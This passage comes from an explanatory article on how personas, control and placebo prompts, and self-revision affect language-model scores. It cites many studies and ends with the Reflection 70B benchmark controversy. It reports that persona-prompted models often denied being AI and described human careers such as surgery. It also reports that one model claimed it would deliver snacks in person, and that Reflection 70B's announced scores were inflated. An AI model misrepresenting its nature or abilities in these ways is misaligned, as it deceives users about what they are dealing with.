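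The paper's biggest gain probably has more to do with how answers were marked than with better algebra. Gemma 3 12B scored 23.2% on AQuA with the step-by-step request and 67.3% with an expert role. AQuA has five options, so 23.2% is close to the 20% expected from guessing, yet the same model solved over 85% of the problems in another arithmetic test. The marking program searched each reply for the first acceptable answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. The role may simply have led the model to write its answer where the program could find it. On a science test called OpenBookQA, the same model's score fell from 85.4% with the bare question to 51.4% with a role.

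*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that personas lowered accuracy on factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model without a persona correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but with a math expert persona it added 3 and 6 and got the wrong answer.

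Hu and colleagues think the persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but they did not test this directly. Some of the drop in scores has a simpler explanation. With expert personas, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.8% on the social science questions, compared with 77.3% without them. Random guessing would have scored about 25%. A model that had only become worse at social science should not do worse than chance, so it probably gave many answers in a form that the test did not accept. All of these models are small, with seven or eight billion weights, and personas may affect a larger model less.

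### What expert personas do change

The same experiments found clearer effects on style. On MT-Bench, where a language model marks open-ended answers out of ten, Hu and colleagues' expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories. The largest gain, 0.65 points, was in extracting information from a text, but the coding score fell by the same amount. When asked for an email requesting feedback on a financial report, the model with a writing persona added a subject line and a numbered list of points to comment on, though the persona gave it no new information about the report.

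In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions and had another model mark the answers out of five. With roles chosen to suit each question, the mark for expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 4.05 without a role and 4.01 with one. Roles helped most with requests for advice, especially about medicine or psychology, but the model did better without a role when asked to explain a concept.

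*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers took real requests in which a user had assigned the model a role and made a second copy of each without the role. They added the same strict rules to both copies, such as a fixed number of sentences or a ban on commas, and used a program to check whether the models complied. The persona lowered compliance by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. Personas also made answers longer, but the added length did not explain the drop.

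Expert depth rose in most of the models, by about 8 points in GPT-5.4 and 18 to 20 in four Qwen3.5 models, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6. One request was for Python code to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. The answer to the plain request described a generic prediction program. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that the large volumes of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The role contains no medical information, so it must have elicited knowledge the model already had, which is useful. It is unclear whether the answers also became more accurate, because the result changed direction when Ji and colleagues used different judges.

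### The kindergartener who does algebra

If personas controlled ability, they should be able to remove it as well. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with 1,568 multiple-choice school exam questions at four levels, from elementary school to the British A-level. The researchers gave three small reasoning models six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher. A model that kept to its role would fail the questions above that role's level. The researchers call correct answers to those questions role-capability leakage.

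With a prompt such as "You are a kindergarten student", the models correctly answered between 81% and 90% of the questions above the role's level. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same across the six roles and with no role. Two larger Gemma models were no better at keeping to their roles.

A judge model rated how well the language of the answers fit each role, with average scores of 1.2 to 1.5 out of 2. The scores varied a lot between roles, so the models may not have sounded convincing in all of them. The best evidence comes from Qwen3.5-4B with fuller role descriptions. For the kindergartener, the model was told that the student did not know fractions or algebra and should use very simple words. Qwen's language scored 1.75 out of 2 across the roles, yet it still answered 87.3% of the above-role questions correctly. The fuller descriptions changed how the model wrote but left its abilities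 almost unchanged, even when it was told that it lacked them.

The researchers then tried explicit restrictions. In one prompt, they gave the model rules against using any knowledge beyond its role. In another, they told it to reply "idk" to questions that were too advanced. A third method, called Injection, combined rules with a ready-made opening for the model's answer that restated its role and what that role could know. The table shows the percentage of above-role questions that each model answered correctly.

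| Prompt | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84.4 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Rules against knowledge beyond the role | 51.9 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| Reply "idk" if too advanced | 37.2 | 43.4 | 80.2 |
| Injection | 49.8 | 52.7 | 24.9 |

The written restrictions had a large effect on Gemma and Qwen but almost none on OLMo, which rarely mentioned its role while reasoning. Injection brought OLMo down to the level of guessing, but it also cut OLMo's accuracy on questions within its role from 88.1% to 51.1%, so the model was no longer imitating a student who knew some things and not others.

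### Why a persona can lower a score more easily than raise it

Like a stated expectation, a persona can raise a model's score only by drawing on ability the model wasn't using, as with the Last Letter puzzle. Lowering a score is easier, because a model that can answer 70 of 100 questions can drop to any score below that by refusing, guessing or choosing wrong options. To reach 80, it would need ten more correct answers, and telling it "you are a world-class physicist" doesn't supply the physics needed to find them.

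A lower score under a persona therefore isn't evidence that the model has lost an ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 42% of the time when Basil and colleagues gave it the wrong field of expertise. At that rate, the 70 correct answers would fall to about 40, even though the model's knowledge would be unchanged. Qwen worked through an Algebra II question correctly when its prompt described it only as a kindergartener, but under Injection it called the question "too hard for me" and chose no option.

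Khan and colleagues report more extreme cases. Gemma 2 9B scored 55.5% on AQuA as an expert but only 3.9% as a poet. Guessing would have scored about 20%, so with the poet persona, the model must often have failed to give an answer that the program could mark.

An expert persona might raise a model's score without adding knowledge, by making the model more willing to guess on difficult questions it would otherwise leave blank. To rule this out, a tester can count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

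How much a persona lowers performance may also depend on how directly it asks for mistakes. Basil and colleagues used a young child persona who "sometimes mixes things up", which is close to an instruction to get things wrong. Sarapat and colleagues' simplest prompt gave only the role and had almost no effect. The two groups used different models and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

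### What the model says about itself

Personas change how a model describes itself much more than they change what it can do. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) asked 16 open-weight models how they had acquired their knowledge and three further questions about their expertise. With an empty system prompt, or one that described an AI assistant, 99.8% to 99.9% of the answers acknowledged being an AI. With one of four professional personas, the average was 36.2%.

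| Persona | Answers that disclosed AI identity |
|---|---|
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

On the first question, the neurosurgeon persona disclosed that it was an AI only 3.8% of the time. In one conversation, the model recounted medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. The prompt had described a renowned surgeon with 25 years of experience, so the model was doing roughly what it had been told to do. Each profession had only one prompt, so the differences between them may come from the biographies rather than the jobs. Under the professional personas, disclosure ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% of answers depending on the model, and the number of weights was a poor predictor of the rate.

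Diep then changed the neurosurgeon's prompt to see whether the models could disclose what they were while keeping the role. The disclosure rate was 22.7% with the original prompt and 66.6% with an added sentence that asked for an honest answer to any question about the model's true nature. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised the rate only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%. The rise to 66.6% shows that many of the original answers left out something the model could readily have stated.

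Asking a model about its own abilities has the same problem, because the reply may repeat the prompt. A model can also describe itself falsely without being given a persona. Marks and colleagues recount that Claude once told Anthropic employees it would bring them snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". Introspection experiments separately test whether a model can ever report accurately on its own states.

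### Why models take on personas

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes the model and the software that runs it as a simulator, and the characters it produces as simulacra. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals if the simulator plays it convincingly, but it exists only through the simulator, which is far more powerful than any one character. On this account, a character can't do anything the model can't, though it may not show everything the model can do.

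*Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) applies this idea to prompts. The model already contains all the characters it can play but doesn't show them all by default, and a role prompt makes it favour the suitable ones. The paper lists long-term memory, writing style and personal situation among a character's traits. Long-term memory is a reasonable trait for a character in a story, but a model can play that character without storing anything.

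Marks and colleagues compare the model to an actor or author with a vast range of characters, one of which is the Assistant. This may explain why expert personas add so little. If post-training has already selected a knowledgeable character, an expert persona has little left to improve, while a toddler persona can make the model perform much worse. An earlier or less thoroughly trained model might benefit more from an expert persona.

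It is harder to explain why a model told to be a kindergartener can still do algebra, because a faithful simulation of a child should make a child's mistakes. Perhaps the prompt gives the Assistant a part to play rather than replacing it, as an adult actor can play a child and still know algebra. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because one could attribute a drop in accuracy to the model becoming the child and the absence of a drop to the model only acting.

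The theories agree that a persona can only draw on what training has put into the model, and Hu and colleagues have some evidence for this. They used a "Safety Monitor" persona to make models refuse harmful requests, and it raised refusals from 53.2% to 70.9% on one set of them. They also tested two models whose further training on reasoning contained no safety examples and had apparently erased the habit of refusing. These models refused almost nothing, with or without the Safety Monitor persona.

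## Which control prompts show whether a description's content did the work?

To find out whether a description's content improved a model's score, a tester needs control prompts that keep some of the description's features, such as its length or headings, but leave out the claim or the method. A higher score with the description than without one isn't enough, because those features could have caused the improvement. In most studies that used such controls, models did about as well with the control as with the full description.

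### Why "no prompt" is a poor comparison

Suppose a firm adds this invented system prompt to the model that totals its invoices:

> **Error monitoring.** You are a self-correcting bookkeeper. You notice your slips as you make them. **Verification.** Add every column twice, from the top and from the bottom, and compare the totals. **Revision.** If the totals differ, find and correct the wrong line before you answer.

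If accuracy rises, the cause might be the claim in the first paragraph or the method in the other two, but it might also be the added length, the headings, the formal tone or a longer answer.

Formatting alone can greatly affect a model's performance. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage", without changing the meaning. They tried ten random formats per task and found a median gap of 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst. The largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Formats that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between worked examples.

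Newer models are still sensitive to format, at least when the task is demanding. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same invented facts as markdown lists, plain text, prose or tables. The models recalled almost everything until the text reached roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, recall fell sharply, by an amount that depended on the format. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats, and no format was best for every model. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that requesting structured output lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 5.3 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and argues that strong models may seem unaffected by format only because the tests are too easy.

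Some of these differences come from how answers are marked, which is also the likely cause of Khan and colleagues' largest gain. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 answers from four models and found that accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could locate the answer in the reply.

A comparison with no prompt can also hide different causes behind similar results. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, studied skills, which are files of reusable instructions that software adds to a coding model's prompt. They tested 117 pairings of a skill with a web development project that it suited. Each model worked with no skill, with the relevant skill, and with an irrelevant skill of nearly the same length. The total effect of the relevant skill then splits into two parts:

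total effect = (irrelevant skill − no skill) + (relevant skill − irrelevant skill)

Yang and Fan call the first difference the length effect and the second the content effect. The table gives both in percentage points of tasks solved within two attempts.

| Model | Total effect | Length effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
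| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The relevant skill seems to have harmed all four models compared with no prompt, but results with an irrelevant skill suggest that the cause differed between them. Sonnet 4 and Qwen showed most or all of the same loss with the irrelevant skill, so a shorter prompt might help them. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, the extra length was almost harmless, and the relevant skill's advice seems to have caused most of the loss. The evidence is stronger for the length effects in Sonnet 4 and Qwen, which were statistically significant, than for the content effects, which were only about a point each. The length effects may not come from length alone, because the irrelevant skill's advice could also distract the model.

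### Five controls for one prompt

No single control removes every rival explanation. The table shows five that the bookkeeping firm could use.

| Control | What the bookkeeping model reads | What it rules out if the full prompt still does better |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence persona | "You are a self-correcting bookkeeper." | Naming the role is enough |
| Labels-only prompt | The three headings with nothing beneath them | The headings and terms are enough |
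| Placebo prompt | Three headed paragraphs of the same length and tone about filing and polite emails | Any text of this length and form would do |
| Mismatched prompt | An equally long prompt for a self-correcting translator, with checks for translations | Any detailed prompt about self-correction would do |
| Opposite instruction | The same headings, with instructions to trust the first total and never add twice | The topic and vocabulary are enough, whatever the advice |

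The placebo in the table removes both the claim and the method, but for a capability description it is worth removing them separately. To test the claim, the firm can keep the instructions about adding twice and replace the first paragraph with equally long remarks about the office. To test the method, it can keep the claim and replace the instructions. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 invoices right with no prompt and 88 with the full prompt. If it gets 88 without the claim and 71 without the method, the improvement came from adding each column twice, and the firm can delete the sentence about noticing slips.

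The labels in a labels-only prompt also carry meaning. The word "Verification" might be enough to make a model verify its answer, and so act as a one-word instruction. Another version with the headings "Part A", "Part B" and "Part C" would show whether the words in the labels matter.

A mismatched prompt can make the matching prompt look good just by lowering the score it is compared with. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, refused questions outside its assigned field. The tester therefore needs to keep the no-prompt condition as a baseline.

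If accuracy falls when a control prompt gives the opposite instruction, that is weak evidence that the original advice helped, because the model may just be following the new instruction. A rise is more informative, because if "never add twice" improves accuracy as much as "add twice" does, the advice can't be the reason for the improvement.

All the prompts should go in the same place. Eliav gave models up to 160 rules at once, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 160 rules, placement mattered at least as much as format in four of the five models, but it helped some and hurt others. Relying on one version of each prompt is also risky, because a three-point gap between a description and its placebo could come from punctuation. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across several plausible formats. Rewriting a prompt tends to change more than the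 writer intends. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), researchers turned 88 skill documents into 352 versions with different levels of detail. They checked that each version kept the essential content, but acknowledge that length, terminology and order could still differ.

### A coding prompt based on Karl Popper

İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, applied several of these controls to a coding prompt. The prompt told the model to reason like a follower of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a theory earns its standing by surviving sincere attempts to refute it. The model had to treat its program as a hypothesis, design severe tests for it, rate their severity numerically, and revise the program before answering. The full prompt was almost 4,900 tokens long.

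The labels-only version kept the Popperian headings and the requirements for the form of the answer, but none of the procedure. The placebo was equally long and gave general advice on good programming, with no mention of Popper's ideas. İşcan defined two effects:

structure effect = labels-only score − no-prompt score

content effect = full-prompt score − labels-only score

Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, made eight attempts at each of 164 programming problems. A program ran every attempt against hundreds of tests, and the model got credit for a problem if at least one attempt passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a frontier model, made one attempt at each of 163 problems.

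| Prompt | Small model, best of eight | Frontier model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 95.1% |
| Labels-only | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Full | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Placebo | 54.3% | 96.9% |

For the small model, the structure effect is 56.7 − 34.8 = 21.9 points, or 36 more problems solved. The content effect is 56.7 − 56.7 = 0. With the full prompt, which contains thousands of tokens of Popperian procedure, the model solved only four more problems than with the placebo, which has a few headings and a required answer format. That difference of 2.4 points could easily be chance.

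The procedure may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the content effect runs from −6.1 to +6.1 points, and the interval for the full prompt's lead over the placebo reaches +9.2. The model also solved 12 problems with the full prompt that it missed with the labels-only prompt, and 12 with the labels-only prompt that it missed with the full one.

A best-of-eight score also overstates what a user would get, because someone still has to find the attempt that works. On a single attempt, the small model's score rose from 5.5% with no prompt to 37.2% with the full one. This is the larger gain and the one a user would notice. But İşcan did not collect single-attempt scores for the labels-only prompt or the placebo, so it is unknown whether either would have matched that gain.

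It is also unclear what "structure" means here. The labels-only prompt specified the form of the answer, and the marking program failed any attempt from which it could not extract the required function. For some of the 36 extra problems, the model may already have been able to write the code but had not presented it in a form the program could read.

The frontier model's scores provide almost no evidence about whether the prompt can help, because of a ceiling effect. With no prompt, Sonnet 4.6 already solved 155 of the 163 problems, so even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 4.9 points, and İşcan had decided in advance to look for a gain of at least five. Based on these scores, none of the prompts seems to have done much harm on easy problems. In an earlier pilot, the full prompt was 14 points ahead, but the pilot used only seven problems, so the lead amounted to a single problem.

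İşcan also asked a language model to grade outputs for a small set of cases. The average grade rose from 4.6 out of 20 with no prompt to 9.1 with labels, 13.2 with labels and a numbered procedure, and 14.4 with the full prompt. These grades don't reliably show that the content beneath the headings helped, because the judge also rewarded labels alone. When İşcan gave it an output that contained only the severity labels, with no code or procedure, it awarded 10 of the 20 points for substance. Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem, because the judge gave very consistent grades when it marked the same work again. Among the biases of language model judges, this one is especially damaging here because a prompt full of technical terms tends to produce answers full of the same terms.

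The study also included an opposite prompt, which told the model to look for confirmation that its program worked. İşcan ran it only at the grading stage, so we don't know whether it would have produced equally good code.

### Profiles for 503 professions

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether detailed professional knowledge in a system prompt helps with scientific questions. It used a public collection of 503 profiles, each describing how a particular kind of scientist or engineer works. The median profile has about 2,500 words on methods, tools, common errors and reporting standards. Kassis works for K-Dense, which made the collection, so the mostly negative results go against the author's apparent interest.

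Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 4,488 questions from nine scientific tests under five system prompts:

- a baseline, "You are a helpful assistant";
- a one-sentence persona, taken from the opening of the matching profile;
- a general guide to scientific rigour, with the same ten headings as the profiles but no reference to any field;
- a mismatched profile from another domain, chosen to be as close as possible in length;
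- the full matching profile.

Accuracy averaged 0.6 percentage points lower with the matching profile than with the baseline (confidence interval −1.5 to +0.2), so the profile probably made little difference on these tests. Accuracy was also 0.5 points lower than with the one-sentence persona, 0.9 lower than with the general guide and 0.3 lower than with the mismatched profile. A cardiologist's profile therefore appears to help no more with a question about the heart than a profile of similar length from another domain. The tests had short answers that a program could mark, so they could not measure whether a profile improves tasks such as designing an experiment.

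With the profiles, the model wrote 1.5 to 2.3 times as many tokens as with the baseline, and a successful answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. The general guide and the mismatched profiles raised costs by similar amounts.

The profile did more harm when the model had to use tools. Kassis gave it 60 bioinformatics problems that required analysing data files, and ran each one three times with each prompt. The model solved 56.7% with the baseline and 46.7% with a bioinformatician's profile. Each run had a limit of 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes. The software resent the whole profile at every step, so the model used up its allowance sooner, hitting a limit in 88 of 180 runs, compared with 61 with the baseline. In the first set of runs, the success rates among those that finished were almost identical, at 87.9% and 87.8%. That suggests the profile did harm by using up tokens and time rather than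 by making the model's reasoning worse, although the prompt may also have affected which problems it finished.

The one large gain shows why the extra controls were worth running. On the SuperGPQA test, many requests failed on the first try because of errors at the model's provider. When Kassis counted those failures as wrong answers, the profile looked far better than the baseline.

| System prompt | First requests that failed | Correct answers at the first try |
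|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.9% | 54.0% |
| General guide | 1.2% | 72.2% |
| Mismatched profile | 0.7% | 71.9% |
| Matching profile | 1.2% | 71.6% |

The matching profile scored 17.6 points above the baseline, but the general guide and the mismatched profile did just as well, so the gain came from something that all long prompts shared. A tester without those two controls might have credited it to expertise. Kassis does not know what caused the gain, but suggests that prompt length may affect how the service handles requests under heavy load. Once the failed requests had been repeated, the matching profile scored only 0.8 points above the baseline on this test, which was not a significant difference.

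### When irrelevant text helps as much

In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) nearly reported a false success. They had trained a small model entirely on French text for BabyLM, a competition for models that learn from no more than 100 million words. They put a list of French words and their English translations before each English question to help the model answer it. Scores on three tests seemed to rise by 5 to 9 points.

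Part of this gain came from an unintended change of answer template, which was English without the word list and French with it. With the same template throughout, the gain fell to about two points. The researchers then replaced the relevant word pairs with random ones, and finally with English words paired with themselves, which contain no translation.

| Text before the question | Average score | Gain |
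|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | |
| Relevant word pairs | 46.1% | +2.3 |
| Unrelated word pairs | 46.4% | +2.6 |
| English words paired with themselves | 45.4% | +1.6 |

The translations can't explain the gain, because unrelated pairs helped at least as much. There may not have been a gain at all. Wasserman and Beauchemin ran this check only after seeing the first results, and when they rebuilt the model from the same material in a different order, its score on a similar test moved by 4.9 points. With that much noise, two-point differences are too small to interpret.

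Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, found no benefit from relevant content in stronger models either. An AI coding agent wrote skills for data cleaning, database querying, statistics and reporting. The placebo was a guide to setting up office supplies, formatted similarly and within 1% of the real skill's length. Across 56 tasks and nine model set-ups, the pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the placebo. None of these differences was significant.

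Huang acknowledges that the study had no skill written by a human expert to serve as a positive control, a treatment already known to work that is included to check whether a trial can detect an effect. The tasks may therefore not have been ones on which any prompt could help much. Huang also cites an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, in which skills curated by people raised success by 16.2 points while those written by models gave no overall benefit. Both were skill files, so the result suggests that good content can matter, although the comparison did not match them for length.

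### Shuffling the content

A tester can also make a placebo by scrambling the information in the original prompt. Suppose the bookkeeping prompt lists each supplier's usual mistakes: Harper leaves out the delivery charge, and Nolan adds tax twice. The placebo swaps the names, so it keeps the same words, headings and length but attaches each warning to the wrong supplier. If the model finds more errors with the true list than with the swapped one, the information caused the improvement.

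*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a model that plays the user of an emotional support chatbot. The model's prompt lists things the user might reveal and labels each with the level of trust the chatbot must earn first. The researchers measured how much more the simulated user revealed to a sympathetic chatbot than to a hurtful one. The score was 0.700 with the labels and 0.590 without them.

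The score may have dropped because the model had learned from prompts with labels and found a prompt without them unfamiliar. To test this, the researchers kept the labels but shuffled which items they applied to. The score was 0.580, no better than with the labels removed, which suggests the drop came from losing the information rather than the familiar format. However, they tested only 100 simulated users, and the drop from 0.700 to 0.590 was not statistically significant. With 321 users, removing the labels lowered the score by just 0.022. There may have been no real loss to explain, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) describes a similar placebo for self-repair, which keeps the form of the error information but removes its content or attaches it to the wrong task.

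Shuffling has its own drawback, because false information can cause errors. A model wrongly told that Nolan leaves out delivery charges may add one that was never due. The gap between the true and swapped lists would then overstate how much the true list helps. Liu and colleagues' third version guards against this by removing the information.

### How a placebo can mislead

Any text a model reads may affect its output, so a placebo prompt may not be inert in the way a placebo pill can be. İşcan's placebo contained sensible programming advice, and the small model's score rose by 19.5 points with it. The headings and length may have produced that rise, or ordinary good advice may have helped about as much as Popperian advice. The labels-only prompt helps distinguish these explanations because it has no advice beneath its headings, and it scored slightly higher than the placebo.

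A placebo can also be harmful. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) found this with competition mathematics. A small model was right 27.7% of the time when it solved a problem afresh, but only 15.5% of the time when it first saw four wrong solutions to that problem. To test whether the wrong solutions had to be relevant to do this damage, Farmanfarmaian replaced them with solutions of about the same length to other problems. Accuracy was then 16.4 points lower than with a fresh start, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer in the irrelevant solutions.

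The four wrong solutions to the right problem led this placebo by 4.5 points, which could be chance, but they were clearly harmful compared with a fresh start. A tester who used only the placebo could have missed that harm, so the no-prompt condition is still necessary even though it proves little by itself. Huang had a similar concern and chose a coherent guide to office supplies over random strings, which might have distracted the model in an unrealistic way. Huang calls the guide "a control, not a harmless placebo".

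A placebo prompt can also set different expectations from the prompt being tested, a problem Boot and colleagues described in brain training. A prompt about filing gives a model less reason to produce an expert's answers than one about a bookkeeper who notices every slip. If the model does better with the second prompt, the improvement could come from the promise of accuracy rather than the checking procedure. Kassis handled this comparatively well, since the general guide opens by calling the model an experienced research scientist and the mismatched profiles also describe experts.

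A tester can check for this problem before the experiment by showing both prompts to fresh copies of the model and asking how well an assistant given each prompt would do. The answers are only self-report, but a large difference between them would be a reason to rewrite the placebo. The tester could also add the same optimistic sentence to both prompts, though it may have less effect in the prompt that already sounds impressive.

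### Is a gain from structure a real gain?

Someone who only wants working code could object that it doesn't matter why a prompt helps. The small model solved 36 more problems with the Popperian prompt, and those programs passed their tests. A prompt that helps a model set out its work is useful even if the Popperian content had no effect.

This is a fair point about the prompt's value, but why the prompt works still affects what the user should do next. If a few headings and a required answer format do as well as 4,900 tokens of procedure, the short version is cheaper to run and leaves more room for the task. Kassis's bioinformatics results show that the extra room can matter. A user who credits the procedure might make it longer instead.

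Gains from structure are also unreliable. They were large for the small model in İşcan's study, but the frontier model's scores left no room for them to show. In Yang and Fan's study, an irrelevant skill made two of the four models worse. Even a relevant skill's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another. One database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on a project by 33 points and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22 each. A user who changes models therefore has to run the comparison again.

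A deeper objection is that structure and content can't be fully separated. Headings that call for a hypothesis, a test and a revision already outline a method, so a labels-only prompt may be a short version of the content. İşcan partly accepts this and describes the content effect only as the benefit of the full procedure beyond the labels. The placebo achieved most of the same gain without any Popperian terms, so they were probably not essential. But the study can't show that the model would have done as well with meaningless headings.

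If the model does equally well when "you are a self-correcting bookkeeper" is removed from the prompt, then any improvement from the full prompt isn't evidence that telling the model it has an ability gave it that ability. The rest of the prompt may still be worth keeping.

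## Does telling a model that it corrects its mistakes make it do so?

Asking a model to check its work can lead it to change many answers without becoming more accurate, because the model may replace right answers with wrong ones as well as fix mistakes. The result depends on the task, how good the first answers were, and whether the model gets any outside information. Training a model on examples of mistakes and corrections seems to help more than asking it to check its work.

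Intrinsic self-correction means revising an answer without outside feedback, tools or any hint that the answer was wrong. Most experiments test it by showing the model its own answer and asking for a review. A system prompt that only says "you catch your own mistakes" helps less, because the model may never review its answer.

### The arithmetic of revision

Let *a* be the share of questions the model gets right at first, *f* the share of its wrong answers that it fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that it breaks. Then:

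second accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that the model repairs. Revision therefore helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab, which is the same as:

f/b > a/(1 − a)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. On review, it fixes 8 of its 40 errors and breaks 7 of its 60 right answers, so it ends up with 61. Its rate of fixing errors is about 1.7 times its rate of breaking right answers, just above the 1.5 times it needs to break even. Anyone who read only the eight successful revisions out of 15 would think the prompt worked well, but the net gain is one question, which could easily be chance.

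The more first answers a model gets right, the harder it is for the model to improve its score by correcting itself. If the model had started with 90 right answers, at the same rates it would have corrected two errors and changed ten or eleven right answers to wrong ones, leaving it with about 81 or 82 right.

Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy when it revised its answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, according to *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026). The model fixed 35% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones, but it had started with 349 wrong answers and 2,921 right ones. It therefore fixed 122 answers and broke 159, which lowered its accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. For accuracy to rise, the fix rate had to be more than 8.4 times the break rate, and it was only 6.4 times.

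### Fresh attempts are the fair rival

Revising an answer takes extra computation, which might have helped just as much if the model had used it to solve the problem again. A fair test therefore gives revising and re-solving the same number of attempts or tokens. For example, if the model answers, criticises and revises in one condition, in the other it can solve the problem three times from scratch, with the most common answer taken as final.

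For example, if a model had a 60% chance of solving each problem, at least two of three attempts would be right about 65% of the time, so a majority vote would beat a revision method that took three steps to reach 61%. Real models gain less from voting because they often repeat the same mistake. Picking the best of the three attempts with an answer key would give 94%, but a user would not have the key, as with İşcan's best-of-eight scores.

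İşcan's research on small coding models shows how much the number of attempts can affect a comparison. *Form, Not Content?* reports that an earlier stage tested 26 procedures for finding faults in the models' own programs, and none did better than fresh attempts when the number of outputs was the same. İşcan also withdrew a result in which a program that chose the settings for each new attempt appeared to beat the best fixed setting by 6 points. The program had been allowed 12 attempts and the alternatives only eight. With eight attempts each, the lead shrank to a non-significant 2.2 points, and the program did no better than choosing settings at random.

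Studies that report gains often leave this comparison out. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does at least report token use for 150 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Accuracy was 68.5% with a plain prompt and 75.0% with Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its first answer. Chain-of-Verification used about 2,000 tokens per problem, and the plain prompt about 800. Asking the model to reason step by step, without revising, used 1,800 tokens and gave 69.5%. So writing more does not seem to explain most of the gain, although several fresh attempts might have raised accuracy as much.

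### The Reflection 70B episode

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced a model called Reflection 70B. He had further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to notice and correct its mistakes before giving its final answer, a method he called reflection tuning. He described the model as "the world's top open-source model".

The Hugging Face page for *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B* gives the system prompt used in training. The prompt begins, "You are a world-class AI system, capable of complex reasoning and reflection." It continues with instructions to reason in one marked section, answer in another, and put corrections between special tags. Because the prompt combined a claim about the model with instructions and an answer format, and the model had been trained to follow it, even a real gain would not have shown that the claim was responsible.

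Outside testers could not reproduce the announced scores. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, found that the model performed about as well as the older Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B, Shumer's starting point, according to Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false*. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a privately hosted version. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that this version did better, but that Artificial Analysis could not confirm which model was running. Users also found signs that the service sometimes passed their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

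Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation about a month after the launch. He denied using Claude and said that a bug in the scoring code had inflated some results. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* (2024) lists the original and revised scores:

| Test | Announced | Revised |
|---|---|---|
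| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |

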